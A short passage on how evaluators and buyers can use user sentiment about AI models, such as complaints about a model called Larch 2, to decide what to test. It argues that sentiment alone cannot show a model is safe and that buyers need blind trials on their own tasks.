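Evaluators can use a sentiment signal to decide when to investigate a model and what to test next. If complaints that Larch 2 invents customers double in a week, someone should rerun saved invoicing prompts and ask a few of the posters for examples. When many users praise or criticise a model for work that no benchmark covers, evaluators can write a test for it to find out whether the users are right.

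Nobody should use the signal alone to claim that a model is safe, since most users never see the behaviour that safety tests look for.

A sentiment score can help a buyer decide which two or three models to try, but it isn't enough to justify buying one. The buyer's staff may do different work from the people who post, under a different contract and with different settings. They should try the models on their own tasks, preferably without knowing which model is which, and check the results against answers they already know.
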